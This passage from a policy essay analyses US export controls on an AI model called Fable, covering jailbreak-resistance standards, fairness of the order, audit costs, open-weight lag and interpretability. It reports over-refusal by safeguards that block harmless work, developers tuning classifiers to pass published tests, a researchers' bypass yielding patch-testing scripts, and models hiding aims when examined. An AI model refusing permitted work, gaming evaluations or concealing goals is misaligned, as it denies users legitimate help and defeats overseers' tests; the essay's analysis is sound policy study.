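The American government has not consistently tried to stay ahead, however. Padilla, the former export official, complained on LinkedIn that the same bureau that stopped Fable has a permissive policy on selling advanced chips to China in exchange for a share of the proceeds, CyberScoop reported. A government that cared mainly about its lead would be unlikely to allow chip sales to its chief rival while denying a Danish hospital the use of a chatbot. Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, also points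 out a conflict in policy toward allies in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*. Washington wants them to build on American technology but sees a risk in sharing the most powerful models with them.

The objection limits the argument for tying foreign access to safety evidence but doesn't defeat it. A government could list the customers it refuses because they serve a rival state, and use safety evidence to decide access for everyone else. A good test result would then help a bank in Brazil get access, but not a supplier to the Chinese army. If the government doesn't separate the two groups, developers may improve their safeguards in the hope of foreign access that it never grants.

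### A standard that some model can meet

Amodei used to think binding rules were premature because nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them. By June 2026, he wanted a qualified third party to test every model above a set computing threshold. The signatories of the open letter don't all favour regulation, but they say any regulation should rest on scientific evaluations developed with industry and academia. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI governance, takes the opposite view in its subtitle, "Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands".

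Testing can support the claim that skilled people failed to get a working attack out of a model in a certain amount of time, but not the claim that nobody ever will. An official can reasonably base a decision on the first claim, provided the rule doesn't require the second.

A rule that required full resistance to jailbreaks, as officials reportedly did at first in June, would block every release, because developers don't know how to achieve it. Other regulators don't require perfection. Amodei compares AI testing to aircraft certification by the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft knowing that some of them will crash.

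A more workable standard would keep a model off the market while it had a known universal jailbreak, tolerate minor narrow ones, and give the developer a fixed time to repair anything in between. The open letter also asks for "appropriate time given to remediate". If Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is right, Fable would have stayed online under this standard while the company trained its new classifier. If the officials are right that the workaround opened the full hacking abilities of Mythos, Fable would have been taken offline immediately. The two sides would still have disagreed, but they would have known that they needed to establish how much of Mythos's hacking ability the workaround opened.

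They would also have needed a definition of harmful help. Katie Moussouris, the security specialist who read the Amazon report, described the method in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. The researchers gave Fable batches of open-source code with known flaws and asked it to look for security problems. When Fable refused, the researchers used "a multistep and manual process" to get scripts that test whether a patch works. Moussouris says this isn't a bypass, because defenders find, fix and test flaws every day.

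She is right about defenders, but a script that checks a patch may have to trigger the flaw, and an attacker might adapt it for use against unpatched machines. Testers can establish that the model wrote the script, but somebody else has to decide whether the public should have it.

Officials may also lack the skill to apply a good standard. Hoefer doubts that the agencies can judge how much a new model adds to what an adversary could already do, because that requires current knowledge of models worldwide. He expects officials to drift towards the much easier test of whether a model has a dangerous ability, which would cover nearly every frontier model. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) recommends that CAISI lead the evaluations but says that it is underfunded and has no confirmed director.

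The second premise is therefore plausible for hacking if the government hires enough examiners. It is much weaker for a model's hidden aims, because auditors who find none may have missed them.

### Prompt and even-handed decisions

The June order was prompt, but it is less clear whether it was even-handed. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the government used export controls selectively against a company it disliked, since the same technique worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and OpenAI received no such order. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. He also quotes Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrating the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, told CyberScoop that some restrictions on frontier models may be justified but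 questioned whether objective security concerns explained this one.

A government could sensibly start with the model it considers strongest, so none of this proves favouritism. But outsiders can't tell an honest decision from a vindictive one when the letter and the evidence are both secret. Krikorian, chief technology officer at Firefox developer Mozilla, complains in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that there was no published threshold, no technical finding and no way to contest the order. He adds that the government's AI testers had orders not to publish during this time.

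Governments can also show favouritism through rewards. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that a developer may gain commercially if the government names it a trusted partner. Without a shared standard, each developer has to bargain with the government alone, and one that the Pentagon has just labelled a supply chain risk can hardly refuse a request. RUSI argues that a shared standard would make the pressure easier to resist, though it would not remove it.

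The Atlantic Council proposes the most detailed remedy. BIS could restrict a model only after CAISI had made a written finding against it. The government would publish which abilities trigger a review, how it distinguishes a bug that a developer can patch from a national emergency, how much notice it must give, and how to appeal. To issue an emergency order, officials would have to find "broad, ongoing harm" in writing and send the finding to congressional committees within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence.

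Under these rules, Congress would have had the evidence against Fable by Sunday, June 14, and the order would have expired on July 12. Lutnick lifted the order on June 30, so the time limit would not have shortened the shutdown. But Anthropic might have bargained differently if it had known the order would lapse.

The requirement of ongoing harm goes too far. Nobody had reported any harm from the Fable bypass, so if the requirement were read literally, officials could not have acted until an attack was under way. Hoefer gives the best reason for letting them act sooner, which is that a government can't take back an ability once it has spread. A written finding of serious and imminent risk would be a better test, and cleared members of Congress could examine any classified part of it.

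A CAISI finding would not be fully independent either, because CAISI and BIS both answer to the commerce secretary. Requiring CAISI to run the same test on every comparable model within about a week of any order could expose favouritism. If the same method got the same exploit out of GPT-5.5, the government would have to restrict both models or explain the difference. Anthropic has asked for rules that apply equally to all frontier developers, and the fact that it would have benefited from this one in June is not a reason to reject it.

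So the third premise describes a system that the United States could build but didn't have in June. The August framework, which is unpublished, has not provided one that outsiders can check.

### What developers would do to pass

In 2025 Amodei expected that making developers disclose their safety practices would lead to a "race to the top". Conditional access would add a financial reward, because a developer that passes the safety checks could sell worldwide.

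The June episode gives this some support. Anthropic trained a new classifier in under three weeks to stop a bypass that it considered minor. But the company had already doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before the launch, by moving staff from other teams, when no rule made foreign access depend on safeguards. Developers also worry about their reputation, attacks, and what officials might do, so one case can't show how much the condition itself adds.

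The reward also depends on what the test measures. If examiners count only the harmful requests that a model blocks, a developer can raise the model's score by making it refuse more requests of every kind. The open letter says that Fable's original protections were so aggressive that security people joked about them on launch day, and the June repair made Fable flag harmless requests even more often.

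Suppose two models each receive 1,000 harmful requests and a million harmless ones. The first refuses 99% of the harmful requests and 2% of the harmless ones, while the second refuses 99.5% and 20%. The second model refuses five more harmful requests than the first, but also 180,000 more harmless ones. An examiner who looked only at the harmful requests would prefer the second model. A good test should therefore include ordinary work, such as fixing a flaw in a hospital's booking system, and lower a model's score for refusing it.

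Developers might also train their safeguards on the test itself. If examiners publish 500 attacks, a developer can teach its classifier to recognise those 500. Examiners could keep a second set secret and replace it often. If a model blocks 99% of the published attacks but only 80% of the secret ones, its developer probably trained the safeguards on the published set.

Hidden findings are a more serious problem. The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if what they disclose can lead to enforcement. The events of June would encourage that silence, because Anthropic lost its two best products the day after Amazon's chief executive mentioned a flaw to officials. An engineer who finds a similar flaw in her own company's model now has a reason to keep quiet. The Atlantic Council proposes that the thresholds for review should not depend on what firms volunteer.

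Examiners can't find every flaw themselves, so the government could also promise a fixed repair period to developers that report their own flaws and deny it to those that conceal them. Amodei wants the law to require developers to report safety incidents promptly, which would make staying silent riskier.

Small firms complain instead that audits cost large companies relatively little. Graylin and Rosenwasser concede that heavy rules can entrench incumbents. The basic audit that Brundage and colleagues describe costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000. That is 5–10% of a year's revenue for a company with revenue of $6 million, and at most 0.01% for one with $6 billion.

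Amodei's computing threshold would spare most small developers, because few of them can afford a training run of that size. He also suggests that the government could license private testers. Competition among them might lower the price, but a developer that chooses its own tester may choose a lenient one, so the government would have to inspect the testers. The government could also pay for the tests itself. Anthropic could afford almost any audit, so its support for mandatory testing could reflect self-interest as well as concern about safety.

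### The lead over open-weight models

Refusing access to a model protects nobody if an attacker can download an equally capable one. For hacking, UK AISI's tests of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 suggest that an equally capable downloadable model becomes available after about four to seven months. A common estimate of the lag in general ability is about four months, though RUSI cautions that people cite such figures more often than they prove them.

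Suppose a developer releases a closed model with a new hacking ability, and the government bars foreigners from using it. If the lag between closed and open models stays the same, an open-weight model with about the same ability will appear four to seven months later. After that, the ban mostly inconveniences honest customers. Such an order should therefore lapse, or need a new justification, once an open model has caught up.

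By the time open-weight models match a restricted model, its developer will probably have a stronger one. Restricting a single model therefore has a limited effect, but restricting each new model in turn could keep foreign attackers who rely on open weights four to seven months behind, for as long as the current lag persists.

Krikorian accepts that an export control can provide "friction and time", but adds that friction is not safety. The value of the time depends on what defenders do with it. He reports that a single Firefox release fixed 271 bugs found by Mythos Preview. But by late May, open-source projects had patched only 97 (about 6%) of the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had disclosed across 281 projects. There were too few people who could check and fix the flaws.

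Many of those people live outside the United States. An order that stops a volunteer in Prague from using the model to repair a widely used program wastes the months it gains. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, similarly argued in SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders experts urge feds not to block Fable access* that policies bind defenders but not attackers. Security leaders at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos also argued that the order hurt defenders more than attackers, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026).

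This is plausible for the June order, which took the models away from everyone who obeyed the law, but nobody seems to have measured the effect. Krikorian says that openness has consistently favoured defenders. Yet if 94% of the disclosed flaws were still unpatched, as his own figures indicate, an attacker with the same model could have found many of them too. He notes that most were not working exploits, which reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. The best policy for those months would keep the strongest hacking abilities from the general public and give them to as many trustworthy defenders as possible, including foreign ones.

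The delay also matters less to some attackers than to others. RUSI points out that an operator's skill and tools matter a great deal. It cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that automated most of an operation against about 30 targets in late 2025, using a commercially available model and the group's own software. Withholding the newest model hinders a group like that less than it hinders a petty criminal. The open letter also suggests that the Chinese government has private capabilities beyond those of the published models. If so, the lag of the open models overstates how far behind the government is.

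On the other hand, the supply of open models could shrink. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that China could restrict future generations of its companies' models, for example after someone used one to attack Chinese interests. Open models would then lag further behind the frontier, and an American refusal of access would have more effect.

Refusing access also has a commercial cost. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and promised customers borderless access. Sakana, a Japanese developer, advertised its own model as free from "the risk of export controls". They also report that Chinese open-weight models made up under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, in late 2024, and roughly 61% of usage among its top models in 2026.

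They attribute too much of this to American restrictions on models. Their article appeared less than three weeks after the order, so most of the rise must have come earlier, and Z.ai can't have trained GLM-5.2 in that time. The order did give rivals a good sales argument for products they already had. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. A published safety condition would probably worry such customers less than a sudden letter, because they could see what might end their access and plan for it.

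The fifth premise is therefore true within limits. Refusal can delay less skilled attackers by some months, and it does more good than harm only if foreign defenders keep their access.

### One model under three rules

Suppose a developer in Seattle runs a model called Heron on its own servers. Without its safety classifiers, Heron can break into weakly defended networks better than any current open-weight model. Testers trying to get past the classifiers have found one minor jailbreak and no universal one. The government could decide whether to allow foreign access based on nationality, screening of each user and use, or tests of the safeguards.

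| Who wants to use Heron | Americans only | Screened users and uses only | Anyone, if the safeguards pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A student in Nairobi who needs help with coursework | Refused | Waits for a check | Admitted |
| A French engineer who works for the developer on a visa | Refused | Admitted after vetting | Admitted |
| A Danish hospital that wants to attack its own network to find flaws | Refused | Admitted, with looser classifiers | Admitted, but the classifiers block the attack |
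| An American criminal | Admitted | Refused, if the check exposes him | Admitted, but the classifiers block most harmful requests |
| A foreign intelligence officer with a front company | Refused, if the developer sees through it | Refused, if the check exposes the company | Admitted, and free to look for a jailbreak |
| A foreign army that wants fuel schedules | Refused, if it is honest about who it is | Refused, if it is honest about who it is | Admitted, since the requests look harmless |

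The nationality rule is hard to enforce. The R Street Institute points out that people can open accounts with little more than an email address, that a virtual private network (VPN) can disguise their location, and that an American can forward a model's answers to anyone. Passport checks would work better on honest users than on spies, and the rule does not restrict American criminals.

A ban on foreign nationals could also hurt the developer. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading American labs are foreign-born, and conclude that such a ban locks most of the engineers out of their own models. This overstates the effect, because many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, whom export law does not count as foreign. But even if the ban excluded far fewer engineers, they could include the people who know how to repair the classifiers.

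A government could narrow the rule to organisations from rival states. The November 2026 rule on remote use of chips already depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Ownership is easier to check than the nationality of every user, and the narrower rule would not affect a Kenyan student. It would also be a more honest way to pursue a rivalry with China than a rule that applies equally to Denmark.

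Of the three rules, only screening gives the Danish hospital what it needs. RUSI accepts that there are reasonable arguments for tiers of access, including versions without guardrails for vetted experts, but it asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what someone denied access can do about it. If the hospital can't find out why officials refused it, screening has the same fault as the June letter.

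Screening also becomes impractical for a mass-market product. If each check takes two hours, one reviewer can screen 200 organisations in ten weeks. Screening a million individual users would take two million hours, which is a year's work for more than 1,000 people.

Testing the safeguards scales much better, because one test covers everyone who uses that version of Heron. The student gets access immediately and the French engineer can keep working. But the test can't identify the army or the intelligence officer, and safeguards strict enough for the public hinder the hospital's security team.

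A sensible government would combine the three. It could let the public everywhere use the version with tested safeguards, screen anyone who wants a version with fewer safeguards, and bar named organisations of rival states from both. OpenAI and Anthropic already divide their products roughly this way. Whether a student in Nairobi can use Heron would then depend on verified safety. The hospital's access would depend more on the security of its accounts and the honesty of its staff.

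### Interpretability as a condition of access

Behavioural tests miss some dangers, such as an aim that a model conceals whenever it recognises that it is being examined. This might seem to imply that foreigners should get a model only after auditors have looked inside it and found no such aim.

This argument depends on a method that can reliably show a model is safe, and interpretability can't yet do that. Amodei, one of interpretability's most prominent advocates, wrote in 2025 that it didn't yet make sense to require interpretability checks by law, because it was unclear what companies should be required to do. He preferred requiring them to disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release. The tests he proposed in June 2026 would cover loss of control, but the published list of requirements doesn't specify interpretability as the testing method.

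Officials could still act on confirmed signs of deception, but a model that deceives foreign customers would probably deceive domestic ones too. Such a finding is a reason to stop the release everywhere, so domestic release rules should cover it as well as the conditions on foreign access.

### Export controls to gain time

In a 2025 essay, Amodei makes a quite different argument about export controls and interpretability. His argument concerns chip exports to China, and no developer or customer would have to pass a test.

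Dario Amodei thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and that it was basically unacceptable to remain ignorant of how they work. He expected interpretability to become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years. He argued that effective, well-enforced chip controls could give the United States and other democracies a lead of one or two years over China. They could use part of that lead to work on interpretability before building the most powerful systems, and still finish ahead. If the United States and China reached such systems at the same time, he argued, competition would make any slowdown practically impossible.

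A two-year lead may be too short. Five to ten years from 2025 is 2030 to 2035, but if powerful AI were otherwise due in 2027, using the whole lead would delay it only to 2029. Amodei would reply that partial progress also helps, since each advance makes faults easier to find. The argument therefore depends on an imperfect method being good enough, or on powerful AI arriving later than he feared.

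Critics also doubt that chip controls produce an American lead. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of tightening restrictions, perhaps because the restrictions forced Chinese companies to build cheaper and more self-sufficient systems. They also report that after Washington approved limited sales of Nvidia's H200, Beijing tried to create demand for Chinese chips by discouraging its developers from buying the H200. That is good evidence that China's government values independence from American suppliers.

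It is weaker evidence that the controls backfired. China might have sought independence anyway, and its developers might have caught up faster if they could have bought all the chips they wanted. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said that whether Chinese companies kept making near-frontier models depended on how many chips they could get.

The United States has not tried the policy he described either. In January 2026 it moved to let Nvidia sell H200s to China, which Amodei called "crazy" and compared to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). If he is right that only effective and well-enforced controls create a lead, the record so far offers little evidence about whether such controls would work, though it suggests that governments find them hard to maintain.

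Even a real lead would not guarantee more time for safety research, because developers could use it to build stronger models. ChinaTalk's interviewer asked Amodei how he could support export controls after warning for years about racing. He answered that the two positions weren't really opposed, and that he worried about the United States and China being equally matched. His answer makes sense if the two countries are the only racers, but American developers also compete with each other, and a lead over China gives OpenAI no reason to wait for Anthropic.

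Amodei's proposals have since moved in that direction. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he called for embedded evaluators, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic could commit to the evaluators by itself, but coordination requires other companies to take part. Companies would not need an agreement to slow down if having a lead were enough to make them do so.

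Graylin and Rosenwasser also question whether a country needs a lead before it can be cautious. China already requires a security assessment and a filing before a company offers a generative model to the public, and more than 700 large models had completed the filing by the end of 2025. They conclude that American developers can no longer use China as an excuse to avoid regulation. They have a point about regulation, but the Chinese rules don't show that China would slow down if the United States did, because a developer can file one model with the authorities while it trains the next as fast as it can.

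The time researchers gain also depends on the size of the American lead. If the whole lead were the four-to-seven-month lag in hacking, and developers agreed to give up half of it, interpretability researchers would gain 2 to 3.5 months.
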